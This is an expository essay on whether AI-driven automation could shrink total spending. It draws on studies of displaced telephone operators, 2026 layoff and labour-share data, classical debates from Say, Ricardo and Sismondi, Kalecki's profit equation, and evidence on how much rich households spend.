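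A larger uncertainty is whether other employers would be hiring. Unemployment in Washington stayed at 10% or more until mid-2010, but employers then recovered and hired people. If most firms were automating at the same time, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move to, and neither study shows what they would earn in that case.

### The telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, operators, usually young women, connected American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The main telephone company, AT&T, was the country's largest employer. Between 1920 and 1940, mechanical switches replaced most local operators at exchanges serving more than half of the network, and callers dialled for themselves.

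Towns switched to dial telephones at different times, partly by chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, got them in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to measure the effects of automation. They compared 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched before 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. They used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual women from one census to the next, even if the women had married and changed their names.

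Women who were already operators did badly. Ten years later, those in cities that had automated were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators than those in other cities, so about a third of the women who would have stayed in the job had lost it. Those who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still worked, automation added about 10 points to the chance of having moved to a lower-paid occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government survey that traced 78 displaced operators a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18, and another 33 had found work elsewhere, though many had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

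Girls who grew up after the change were no less likely to have jobs as young women, even though the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% almost at once. The cuts eliminated about 2% of all the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, and because turnover among operators was high, they may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of this group. More young women became typists and secretaries, and others went into lower-paid work such as serving food. Wage records from the period are patchy, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's pay fell much. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which is consistent with reinstatement.

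The recovery varied by place. In cities that depended on manufacturing, and where the Great Depression had reduced spending, job losses outweighed new openings. New tasks therefore seem to appear more readily when customers are spending. If mass layoffs reduced total spending, firms would also have less reason to create the jobs that are supposed to replace the old ones.

AT&T also replaced its telephone operators slowly. Inventors had built mechanical switches in the 1880s, but *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) found that the company took nearly a century to automate the operators' work completely. Displaced operators would have had a much harder time recovering their incomes if a general technology had taken over typing and secretarial work in the same years.

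### How people can lose income while everyone has a job

Displaced workers can suffer lasting income losses even at full employment, because the unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers who each earn $50,000, and every year 20 of them lose their jobs and quickly find others that pay 20% less. After five years, 100 people each earn $10,000 less than before, but unemployment has hardly changed. The town's total wages have dropped by $1 million, or 2%. Raises of a little over 2% for the other 900 workers during those five years would offset that drop.

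This is also why studies of individuals do not directly answer the question about demand. A shop's sales are unaffected if a young typist spends the money that a former operator no longer has. Total spending depends on the combined income of all workers, including people who start work later. That income can hold up even when displaced workers lose earnings, as it seems to have done for young women in the dial-telephone cities. It can also fall by more than the displaced workers' losses if they compete for the remaining jobs and push down everyone's pay.

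### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

If AI is following the same pattern, beginners might find it harder to get certain jobs well before total employment changes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, found evidence of this in records from the payroll company ADP. According to Lichtenberg, the paper's main result is that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment fell by 16%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, not in those where it helps them work.

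The 16% decline is relative to less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 16% of the exposed jobs disappeared. If less exposed jobs grew by 10% over the same period, a fall of about 8% in the exposed ones would produce the same figure. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also compared workers within the same firm at the same time, so a bad year for a whole company should not distort the result.

Critics doubt that AI caused the gap. Casilli, in *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, quotes several objections from Christian Gärtner, a professor of human resources in Munich. ADP's customers are mostly service firms, so they don't represent the whole economy. The measures of exposure rely partly on ratings by an AI model and on what people ask a chatbot, which may have little to do with their jobs. The fall in hiring also began in late 2022, before generative AI could have replaced many people.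 For example, firms may have hired too many programmers after the pandemic and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues acknowledge that comparing workers within a firm does not rule this out.

Casilli, a sociologist, suspects that firms now use many young people as freelancers, who do not appear in payroll records. If he is right, some of the income these workers seem to have lost is still being earned but is missing from those records. He gives no figures to support this.

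Studies of the whole workforce have found that AI has had very little effect on employment. Lichtenberg lists several that Andreessen Horowitz cites, including a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper in which more than 90% of firms saw no effect on their employment over the previous three years. A Census Bureau study found small changes, with nearly as many increases as decreases. Imas told Patel that hiring of junior software developers had fallen somewhat below its earlier trend, while demand for senior ones had if anything grown.

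These findings date from spring 2026 or earlier, so they reflect the effects of weaker systems. They are evidence that mass displacement has not yet begun, but they are less informative about 2027.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same figures. This was 28% of the total and more than 16 times October's number. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

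In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI as a reason for layoffs and connect it to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

Announced job cuts of all kinds fell by 41%, to 692,510, between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. This offers limited reassurance, because more than half of the drop came from government, which had announced an unusually large number of cuts in 2025. Cuts at technology companies rose by 16%.

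Employers choose the AI label themselves, and as with Block's layoffs, there are good reasons to distrust it. Imas told Patel that he worries about firms copying each other's layoffs to avoid looking behind on AI, even if the cuts leave them worse off. Casilli argues that executives use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted anyway. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a more useful test from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast, which is whether a layoff plan names the work that AI will change.

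The count can also be too low, because it misses firms that use AI and stop hiring graduates without announcing it. But even if AI caused all 142,393 cuts, they would amount to fewer than one for every thousand employed Americans.

### Unemployment and the labour share in 2026

The American unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If mass displacement were starting, both figures would be rising.

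However, unemployment has fallen partly because few new people are looking for work. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, and the labour force shrank by 178,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged only 47,000 a month over three months, enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. The share of adults with a job, 59.3%, had barely changed since January. So people have not left work in large numbers, but the falling unemployment rate makes the job market look stronger than it is.

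None of these figures would capture the pay cut of a programmer who now earns half her old salary as a carer. The labour share would, because it measures workers' pay as a share of the economy's income. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argues that a fall in the labour share is the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents. AI agents can replace some workers almost perfectly, so if their price halves, firms should more than double their use of them, and more of the economy's income should go to owners. Economists long assumed that when machines got cheaper, firms bought only proportionately more of them, which left owners' and workers' shares of income unchanged.

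According to Prakken, the labour share in American private business outside farming fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but did not fall further between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. He had to correct the official measure to see this, because it counts sales taxes and customs duties as part of the total to be shared, though neither workers nor owners receive that money. The recent rise in tariffs has increased the amount.

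Suppose businesses sell output worth 100, of which 58 goes to workers, 37 to owners and 5 to the government in taxes. Workers get 58% of the total, or 61% of what workers and owners receive together. If the taxes rise to 10, workers might get 55 and owners 35. The workers' share of the total has dropped to 55%, which might look like the effect of AI, but they still get 61% of what the two groups receive.

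Prakken allows that the average may hide losses in particular industries, that the effect may need more time, and that statisticians may revise the data. The earlier decline is also disputed. Imas mentioned to Patel a paper by an economist named Atkinson, which finds that the share has not fallen if the accounting rules stay the same. The share can also hold steady while income shifts among workers, for example if a few AI engineers earn much more and many clerks earn less. Still, the share is the best available test of the third premise for workers as a whole, and up to March 2026 it showed no sign that they were losing income to owners.

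### Work that people value for human contact

Some jobs might keep their value even if machines could do everything. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas groups them into a "relational sector" of goods and services that customers value partly because a person provides them. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each shop. He also includes nurses, teachers, therapists and childcare workers. Together these fields employ nearly 50 million Americans.

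Imas expects that as machines make other things cheap, spending will move toward such work. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed; today fewer than 2% do. As food became cheaper, people spent some of the savings on other things, and Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over three-quarters of such shifts between industries. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio is even higher for eating out, entertainment and education.

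In an experiment, Imas and a colleague asked people to bid for art prints. People bid 44% more when told that a print was the only copy if a person had made it, but only 21% more if AI had been involved. This suggests that people value a human maker for more than the picture, though buying art is very different from choosing a nurse. Hospitals currently pay nurses for skills that machines lack as well as for their company. Nobody has measured how much patients would pay to keep a human nurse if a machine did the job equally well, and Imas told Patel that economists need this kind of data.

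The sector would also have to grow a great deal. Employing all of the roughly 165 million US workers in relational jobs, at those jobs' current average pay, would require more than triple the spending on them. If spending grew more slowly than the number of applicants, wages would fall. Imas, who now directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, claims only that the labour share will remain substantial, not that it will stay where it is. He told Fortune that much depends on how fast the change comes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*).

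Trammell takes the idea seriously but doubts that it will keep the labour share high. He begins with a hypothetical case in its favour, in which machine-made goods can give people ten times as much satisfaction as human services ever could, but machines keep making more of them. Eventually people have so many of these goods that they value even a modest concert more than another doubling of everything else, and nearly all spending goes to the performers.

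This hasn't happened, he argues, because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead they bought cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because other companies kept inventing alternatives. Human services also take up time, so if machines could offer far better entertainment, many people might not attend an ordinary concert even for free.

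Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, since most of the work he has in mind is in fields such as medicine, teaching and hospitality. This makes his sector much larger than Trammell's examples suggest. But his reply doesn't show that patients and parents will still prefer people once machines are better at every other part of the job, and neither economist has direct evidence on this.

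Trammell also distinguishes the labour share from wages. Workers could receive a shrinking fraction of total income and still earn more than they do now if total income grew fast enough. He thinks wages might well rise, though he does not rule out their falling to zero. If they rose, a nurse could buy more than she does today, while nearly all the additional income went to the owners of the machines.

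## Where the saved wages go

The argument's fourth premise is that the people who receive the saved wages do not spend them. When a firm stops paying a worker, it can keep the money as profit, give it to customers through lower prices, or pay it to the companies that supply AI, chips and electricity. In each case, the money reaches people who might spend it.

### Following $100 of saved wages

Suppose a firm lays off a worker and saves $100 in wages. It pays $30 for AI that does the same work, lowers its prices enough to save customers $40 in total, and keeps the other $30 as profit. The worker used to spend $90 of the $100 and now has no income. As in Imas's example, other workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents.

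The customers get the same goods for $40 less. If they are ordinary working households, they spend $36 of this on other things. The firm's owners spend $6 of their extra profit and save $24.

The $30 for AI goes to a company that pays its staff, a chip maker and a power company, and those firms pay their own staff and suppliers. Leaving aside taxes and imports, all of the $30 eventually becomes somebody's wages or profit. If $10 becomes wages and $20 becomes profit, the recipients spend $9 of the wages and $4 of the profit.

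Together these households spend $55, which is $35 less than the worker did. The table compares this with what happens if the firm passes on none or all of the $70 it saves after paying for AI.

| Spending by | No price cut | $40 price cut | $70 price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $0 | $36 | $63 |
| The firm's owners | $14 | $6 | $0 |
| Workers and owners at AI suppliers | $13 | $13 | $13 |
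| Total | $27 | $55 | $76 |
| Shortfall from the worker's $90 | $63 | $35 | $14 |

Competition therefore makes a large difference. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo expected that the first firm to use a new machine would make large profits until competitors adopted it and the price of the goods fell to the cost of production. If AI follows this pattern, the shortfall will be largest in the first years. It could last if a few AI companies have no serious rivals and can charge more, because the saved wages would then become their profit. Lower prices also raise spending less if most of the customers are rich.

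Households now save the missing $35, but some of it may still return as spending. If a company borrows it to build a warehouse, the builders receive it. If an owner buys existing shares or an old house, the money goes to the seller and adds to demand only when the seller or someone after them buys something new. If an owner pays off a loan, the bank has to find another borrower. Money that goes to a foreign chip maker returns if foreigners buy more of the country's exports. Interest rates are supposed to match saving with borrowing, and the shortfall lasts only if they fail.

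### Can there be too much of everything?

Economists first argued about this at length after the Napoleonic Wars. According to Luxemburg's *The Accumulation of Capital*, English merchants were selling their stocks in Italy, Germany, Russia and Brazil at losses of 25% to 33%. Shops at the Cape of Good Hope were full of European goods that nobody bought even below the European price. Meanwhile, stocking-makers in Nottingham said they worked 14 to 16 hours a day for four to seven shillings a week and sometimes put their children to bed hungry.

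In *Of the Market for Products* (1819), the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say denied that a country could produce too much of everything. To manufacturers who complained that customers had no money, he replied that customers get money by selling things they have produced. A farmer whose harvest fails, for example, cannot buy woollen cloth. When cloth piles up unsold, Say argued, other people have probably produced too little to exchange for it. He expected producers to switch to the scarce goods, which would be unusually profitable, and so end the glut. He pointed out that the French of his day bought and sold five or six times as much as their ancestors had around 1400, which would have been impossible if extra output had found no buyers.

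Economists call this Say's law. Albrecht relied on one part of it, the accounting fact that all output is somebody's income. This holds even for a mill without weavers, because its owners and suppliers receive the whole value of its cloth.

The law also assumes that people soon spend the money they earn. Say thought sellers would hurry to spend it because money can lose its value, and that they could get rid of it only by buying some product. But the owner who saves $24 in the example can leave it in a bank, so the income from production, though enough to buy the output, may not be spent.

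The Swiss economist Simonde de Sismondi attacked Say and Ricardo for telling manufacturers that they would always find customers. In the passages that Luxemburg quotes, he argues that income limits consumption and that producers should count only on customers who have an income. In an 1820 reply to a follower of Ricardo, which Luxemburg also quotes, he describes booksellers exchanging books with one another at the Leipzig fair. After the exchange, the booksellers still need readers who want the books and will pay for them.

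This shows that a sale between traders is different from a sale to a final customer. It doesn't fully answer Say, because whoever earned the income from making the books could have spent it on books or something else. To explain a general glut, Sismondi also needs a reason why people don't spend their income.

Thomas Malthus, the English economist known for his work on population, argued in 1820 that landowners and manufacturers could save so much that goods of every kind would go unsold, and that an economy therefore benefited from rich people who consumed without producing. Ricardo disagreed with him at length in his *Notes on Malthus's Principles of Political Economy*.

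The disagreement affects what a government can do. Say's example was a priest who buys a gown with tax money. He thought this added nothing to demand, since the taxpayer would have bought something else. If Malthus was right that people can save too much, the priest's purchase does add to demand whenever the taxpayer would have left the money idle.

### Ricardo on machinery

Ricardo never accepted that there could be a general glut, but in 1821 he wrote in a new chapter, "On Machinery", that he had been wrong to think machines could not harm workers. He had believed that everyone gained from them. He had reasoned that if stocking-makers could suddenly produce four times as much and customers wanted only twice as much, some of the workers would lose their jobs, but the money that had paid them would employ them to make something else.

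In his example, a capitalist has £20,000 of capital: £7,000 in buildings and tools, and £13,000 to pay a year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. This replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, which the capitalist consumes.

One year he has half of the workers build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for wages, so he has to dismiss more than half of his workers. From then on, the machine and the remaining workers produce £7,500 of goods a year, half the old amount, which is still enough to replace the £5,500 and give him his £2,000.

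Ricardo called total output the gross produce and the part left for owners the net produce. The capitalist cares only about the net produce, so he has no reason to mind if the gross produce falls by half. Workers live on the rest of the gross produce, so many of them lose their living when it falls. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machines were often bad for them was not simply prejudice or error.

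No goods go unsold in this example. Ricardo considered who would supply the missing cloth if a clothier's machine led him to make less. The buyers had been farmers, who exchanged corn for cloth, and the clothier fed his workers with the corn. With fewer workers, he needs less corn, so the farmers move their capital into making cloth for themselves. Production shifts towards people who can still pay, and less is produced of what the dismissed workers used to consume.

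Say's law could therefore be true of an economy whose workers have become poor, because all goods can find buyers even if workers can't afford them.

Ricardo's £20,000 example ends with lower output, but he gave another in which output rises. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that the food for 50 of them could instead feed horses that do more work. He replaces those 50 with horses and harvests more than before. Of the outcomes people now predict for AI, the closest to this example is growth that leaves many people without income.

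Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, find two sets of assumptions under which the £20,000 example works. One is that the new machine makes a "non-basic" good, which other industries do not need, directly or indirectly, for their own production. AI does not fit that assumption, so the example is more useful as evidence that machines can harm workers than as a forecast of how much AI would harm them.

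Ricardo also expected the harm to be temporary in most cases. He had assumed a sudden invention to make his argument clear, but real inventions spread gradually. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and their savings would eventually employ as many people as before. He opposed discouraging machinery because owners would then take their capital abroad. Capital kept at home always created some work, he argued, because people had to build and operate the machines. That argument would be much weaker if machines could build and operate one another.

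### Where total profits come from

In 1908 Jerome Levy, an American wholesaler of knitted goods, realized that when he spent $1,000 on rent, stock and wages expecting to get $1,100 back, he did not know where the extra $100 came from. He spent years working out the answer (Levy 2000, *Profits*). The Polish economist Michał Kalecki later reached essentially the same result by a shorter route.

Kalecki began with an economy that has no government or foreign trade. Everything it produces is income to somebody, as either profits or wages. Everything it produces is also something that somebody buys, so

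profits + wages = investment + owners' consumption + workers' consumption.

If workers spend all their wages, the wages on the left equal the workers' consumption on the right. Taking both away leaves

profits = investment + owners' consumption.

With a government, foreign trade and workers who save, the equation in Kalecki (1971) becomes

profits after tax = investment + owners' consumption + government deficit + net exports − workers' saving.

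Net exports are exports minus imports. The government deficit adds to profits because the government pays more into the private economy than it takes out in taxes. *Where do profits come from?* explains that investment adds to profits because it brings revenue to one business without being a cost to another. A firm that buys a machine counts the expense gradually, as the machine wears out, and Kalecki measured profits before subtracting that expense.

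Wages enter the equation only through the part that workers save. If firms as a group cut a dollar of wages that workers would have spent, their costs and sales both fall by a dollar.

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show by itself whether spending determines profits or the reverse. Kalecki argued that spending determines profits, because owners can decide to invest or consume more next year but cannot decide to earn more. Most of this year's investment also follows from orders that firms placed earlier. So cutting wages raises firms' combined profits only if somebody also spends more or workers save less.

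### What happens when wages fall

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers, who spend it all. Investment is 25 and owners consume 15, so profits are 40. Firms then automate enough work that wages fall to 50 of every 100 in sales, and they expect profits of 50.

If investment and owners' consumption stay the same, profits stay at 40. Wages first fall by 10, so sales fall by 10. Workers now receive and spend half of each dollar of sales, so the multiplier is 2 and output falls by 20 in total, to 80. Profits are half of that, which is still 40. Firms save 20 on wages, twice the initial amount, but they also lose 20 in sales.

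The table compares this result with three others.

| | Before automation | Investment unchanged | Investment rises by 10 | Government borrows 10 for benefits | Investment falls by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 25 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| Owners' consumption | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 35 |
| Output | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 35 |
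| Profits | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 35 |

If firms invest another 10, for example in data centres, output does not fall and owners get the profits they expected. Workers still consume less than before, because part of the economy now makes machines instead of goods for them. If firms instead respond to their idle capacity by investing less, output falls further and owners lose too. This is the only column in which the outcome Martin Ford describes begins to occur.

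When the government borrows 10 from owners and pays it to people who have lost wages, workers consume as much as they did before automation, and profits rise. If the government taxed owners instead, and they paid the 10 out of their savings without consuming or investing less, output would again be 100 and their profits after tax would be 40, the same as if the government did nothing. Kalecki (1968) pointed out in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics* that taxing workers to pay for the spending would not help, because they would have to cut their own consumption.

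An export surplus of 10 would also bring output back to 100. This supports Ford's point that exports could save a single country that automates early. But one country's surplus is another's deficit, so not every country can use this remedy at once. Luxemburg believed that capitalism could grow only by selling to people outside it, and she counted all such exports as a gain. Kalecki corrected her by pointing out that only the excess of exports over imports adds to profits, because spending on imports leaves less for domestic goods.

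These examples simplify owners' behaviour. When profits rise, owners usually consume more after a while. Kalecki estimated from American figures for 1929 to 1940 that they consumed roughly 25% to 30% of an additional dollar of profit. If that were still true, the owners in the third column would eventually spend another 2.5 to 3 of their extra 10.

Workers can also limit the fall in spending by drawing on their savings. Kalecki thought workers saved almost nothing, but Levy objects that many now have pension funds. If the workers in the second column drew 5 from their savings, profits would rise to 45 and output to 90. Spending could therefore hold up for a year or two after mass layoffs and then drop when the savings ran out.

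Prices are a more serious complication. The examples assume that firms respond to weak sales by producing less. If they cut prices by 20% instead, and owners and firms kept spending the same number of dollars, spending of 80 would buy all the output that used to cost 100. But Kalecki assumed that owners and firms decide how many dinners and machines to buy, so when prices fall, they spend fewer dollars and sales stay as weak as before.

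### Profits without wage-earning customers

In principle, the wages in this economy could fall to zero. If firms invested 60 and owners consumed 40, output would be 100 and all of it would be profit. Sales can therefore continue without wages, because firms as a group can sell to owners, other firms, governments or foreigners.

The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky took this idea to its extreme. *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (Bukharin, 1925) quotes his argument that the size of the market in a capitalist economy does not depend on how much people consume. When a machine replaces a worker, he argued, demand for consumer goods falls, but other demand can grow to replace it. Factories could produce coal and steel in order to produce more coal and steel. He replied to critics who found this absurd that capitalists produce for profit, and that coal is as good a product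 as bread if it is profitable.

Kalecki admired this reply but thought Tugan-Baranovsky had confused what could happen with what does happen. Enough investment would always make up for lost consumption, but Tugan-Baranovsky had given no reason why owners would invest that much.

Kalecki used an example to show how fragile such growth is. Each year, 3% of an economy's stock of machinery wears out and firms invest an amount equal to 7% of the stock, so it grows by 4%. Firms can sell everything they make, which encourages them to keep investing at this rate. Then they become slightly more cautious and invest only 6%, which is about 14% less than before. If the shares of wages and profits don't change, wages, profits and output all fall by about 14% relative to the stock of machinery. Firms now have idle machines, so even 6% looks like too much, and they cut investment again.

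Kalecki saw no reason why the economy had to return to its old growth, though many economists would call the downturn an ordinary recession and expect a recovery. He thought the economy might settle at a level where firms only replace what wears out. A stream of inventions could prevent this, he thought, because a firm with the latest machines expects to beat those that bought theirs earlier. AI may be such an invention, since it gives firms a reason to build data centres while reducing wages. But Kalecki warned that inventions might not bring enough investment to keep all the machines in use. In the example, output stays at 100 only if the extra investment of 10 continues every year.

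## Whether owners' spending could replace workers' spending

If AI moves income from workers to owners, total spending will fall unless owners buy more, for themselves or for their firms. The fourth premise is that they won't, because they already have most of what they want. Imas's essay on negative growth shows how strong that assumption has to be.

### How much more people would have to buy

On Imas's island, each owner would have to want 1,000 fish and coconuts a day, instead of 20, to keep all the machines busy. The outcome also depends on who controls the beach and the groves. The owners supply the nets and ladders, but 100 hungry people could probably make their own. If nobody stopped them, they could go on fishing and selling to one another, and the island would have a poor manual economy beside a rich automated one.

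In Imas's numerical model, output falls from 100 to about 52 when the labour share drops from 60% to 5%, partly because baseline purchases rise only from 38 to 40. To see how much depends on that small rise, call the labour share s, and let g be baseline purchases after automation divided by their earlier level. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20, so the average MPC is 0.2 + 0.7s, and output is

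38g ÷ (0.8 − 0.7s).

Output stays at 100 when

s = (0.8 − 0.38g) ÷ 0.7.

If the labour share falls below this level, the economy shrinks.

| Rise in baseline purchases | Output falls if the labour share drops below |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |
| More than about 110% | Output rises at any labour share |

Prices fall by 30% in Imas's example. If households kept spending the same number of dollars on baseline goods, they could buy 43% more of them, and the threshold would be about 37%. To buy twice as many, they would have to spend 40% more. People do this with some products when prices fall, but it would be surprising if they did so with everything they buy.

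Owners could also replace workers' lost spending by spending more of their own income. With the labour share at 5% and baseline purchases at 40, output would stay at 100 if owners spent about 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that households make their baseline purchases whatever they earn. If workers and owners each spend exactly their income before automation, workers must be buying 6 of the baseline 38 and owners 32. If both amounts rise by 5% after automation, workers spend almost 9 but earn less than 3, so somebody has to lend or give them the difference. If nobody does, output falls to about 44.

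Imas still thinks the economy is unlikely to shrink. He expects automation to be gradual, partly because some work requires trust or physical presence and some regulations require a human decision. In his interview with Patel, he said the economy would contract only if there were a hard limit on what owners want and their unspent money never became investment. Trammell told him that these conditions were very implausible, and Imas replied that this was the point of his essay.

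In his own model, however, output falls by nearly half even without a hard limit on how much owners want, because the model has no investment. His confidence therefore depends heavily on owners' savings paying for new machines and buildings.

### Whether people run out of things to want

The best evidence of satiation concerns single goods. According to Imas's essay, lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000. People did not buy 40,000 times as much light. One reader of the essay put the increase at about 13,000 times per person, but named no source. If that is right, people spend about a third as much on light as their ancestors did and can spend the rest on something else.

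Inventors have kept creating new things to buy. Imas mentions air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games, and suggests that AI could add personal companions, virtual reality and treatments that extend life. Rich owners would probably pay a lot for extra years of life.

Trammell's Mongolian economist overlooked inventions of this kind. In a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell simplifies the example to a society whose only good is the horse, where no data could show how much people would value cars. Trammell argues in a paper that standard growth models make the same mistake by leaving out new products, and so exaggerate how much people's desire to consume will fall as the economy grows, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023).

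Another point in the same abstract supports the pessimists. People who want little more of today's goods may save a lot because they expect their money to buy something better later. An owner who has enough of everything on sale in 2027 might keep her money for the products of 2037. New goods would eventually give her a reason to spend, but her waiting could reduce demand for years.

Even when owners do buy new goods, the people whom machines replaced get none of the revenue if machines make those goods too.

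The desire for status may be harder to satisfy than the desire for comfort, since someone who wants a bigger house than the neighbours' will want another when the neighbours build. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas bases part of his case for human work on this desire for exclusivity. Buying an old painting for status doesn't add directly to output, but commissioning a yacht does, and hiring dancers for a party also pays wages. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires dancers and martial arts instructors. But he notes that most of Zuckerberg's wealth is in Meta shares, and that Zuckerberg would rather let the company build data centres than take the money out and spend it.

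### Why mass-market firms could still lose their customers

Even if owners spend freely, they may not buy from the firms that used to sell to workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that mass-market firms cannot quickly switch to selling luxuries. A maker of cheap furniture, for example, has factories, shops, a brand and trained staff that suit its present customers. If it stopped automating while it tried to move into handmade furniture, it would lose cost savings immediately, but the luxury sales might take years to arrive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a study of aerospace plant closings by Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro as evidence that firms struggle to put equipment to new uses.

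They also consider what happens if owners spend part of their profits at the same firms. In the example with seven firms, automating a task saves 0.7 of a wage and removes 0.35 of workers' spending. Leaving aside the cost of fitting AI to the task, owners would have to spend half of the saving at these firms to replace the lost sales. If they spent a fifth, the firms would get back 0.14 and still be 0.21 short. If AI cost 0.8 of a wage, it would save only 0.2, and owners could not replace the lost 0.35 even by spending all of it. Owners can replace workers as customers more easily when AI is cheap, because they have more money left to spend.

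Owners' spending hardly changes how much firms automate. With k = 1, each of the seven firms automates 65% of its tasks if owners buy nothing from them, and 64% if owners spend a fifth of their profits on the firms' products.

The difficulty of retooling is a good reason to expect losses at particular firms, but a weaker reason to expect total output to fall, because other companies can make what owners want. A shipyard with more yacht orders can hire people who used to build cheap furniture, though they may need training and the yard may need to expand. This could take years, but AI good enough to replace most workers might speed it up by designing new products and reprogramming factories.

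### How much of an extra dollar rich households spend

Imas chose the figures of 90 and 20 cents for his example, and real households may differ less. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve note by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), estimates that an extra dollar of wealth raises yearly spending by about 0.8 cents among the fifth of American households with the highest incomes and by about 7.5 cents among the other four-fifths.

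These numbers are much smaller than Imas's because they measure spending out of wealth, while his measure spending out of income. A dollar of shares that returns 4% a year earns its owner 4 cents. An owner who spends 0.8 cents more is spending a fifth of that income, which happens to match Imas's 20 cents. The other households spend more than the 4 cents, so they must be spending some of the extra wealth itself.

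Beach and colleagues use this difference to explain why Americans spent less than expected after the 2008 financial crisis. From 2012 to 2019, consumption was about 4.5% lower than its earlier relationship with income and wealth predicted. Rising share prices had made high-income households much richer, but these households spent little of the gain. When the researchers allow for who held the wealth, they can explain about 89% of the shortfall.

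This is some of the best evidence for the fourth premise, but the effect was modest, and the American economy grew throughout those years. The estimates come from national totals, so other changes after 2012 could explain part of the shortfall. Beach and colleagues do not try to rule out every alternative.

*Estimating the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, examines how individual households' incomes and spending change over two years. It finds that wealthier households spend less of each additional dollar of income, but that this difference affects total spending less than some economists had thought. An earlier calculation found that moving a large amount of income from the richest 1% to everyone else would raise consumption by $440 billion a year, or 5%. The Boston study's estimate is $230 billion.

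The two studies' estimates for the average household differ widely. The Boston study finds an overall MPC of about 10 cents, while Beach and colleagues estimate that Americans spend about 65 cents of each extra dollar of income other than benefits. This is possibly because people save much of a temporary raise but spend more of one they expect to last. Automation would change incomes permanently, so the higher figure may be the better guide.

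*Consumption Heterogeneity* (Crawley and Kuchler, 2023) finds that households with more liquid wealth, which they can spend at short notice, have much lower MPCs. A laid-off engineer with large savings might hardly cut back at first, while a shop owner who is short of cash might spend most of any extra profit. Imas's division of people into workers and owners leaves out such cases.

*Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect the very richest to spend little of their wealth. If people enjoy wealth for its own sake, and this desire fades more slowly than their desire to consume, then the fraction of their wealth that they consume each year falls towards zero as they get richer. Their consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than their wealth. For example, if spending rose with the square root of wealth, someone 100 times as rich would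 spend only ten times as much. A hundred people sharing the same fortune equally would together spend ten times as much as a single owner.

### The richest tenth's share of American spending

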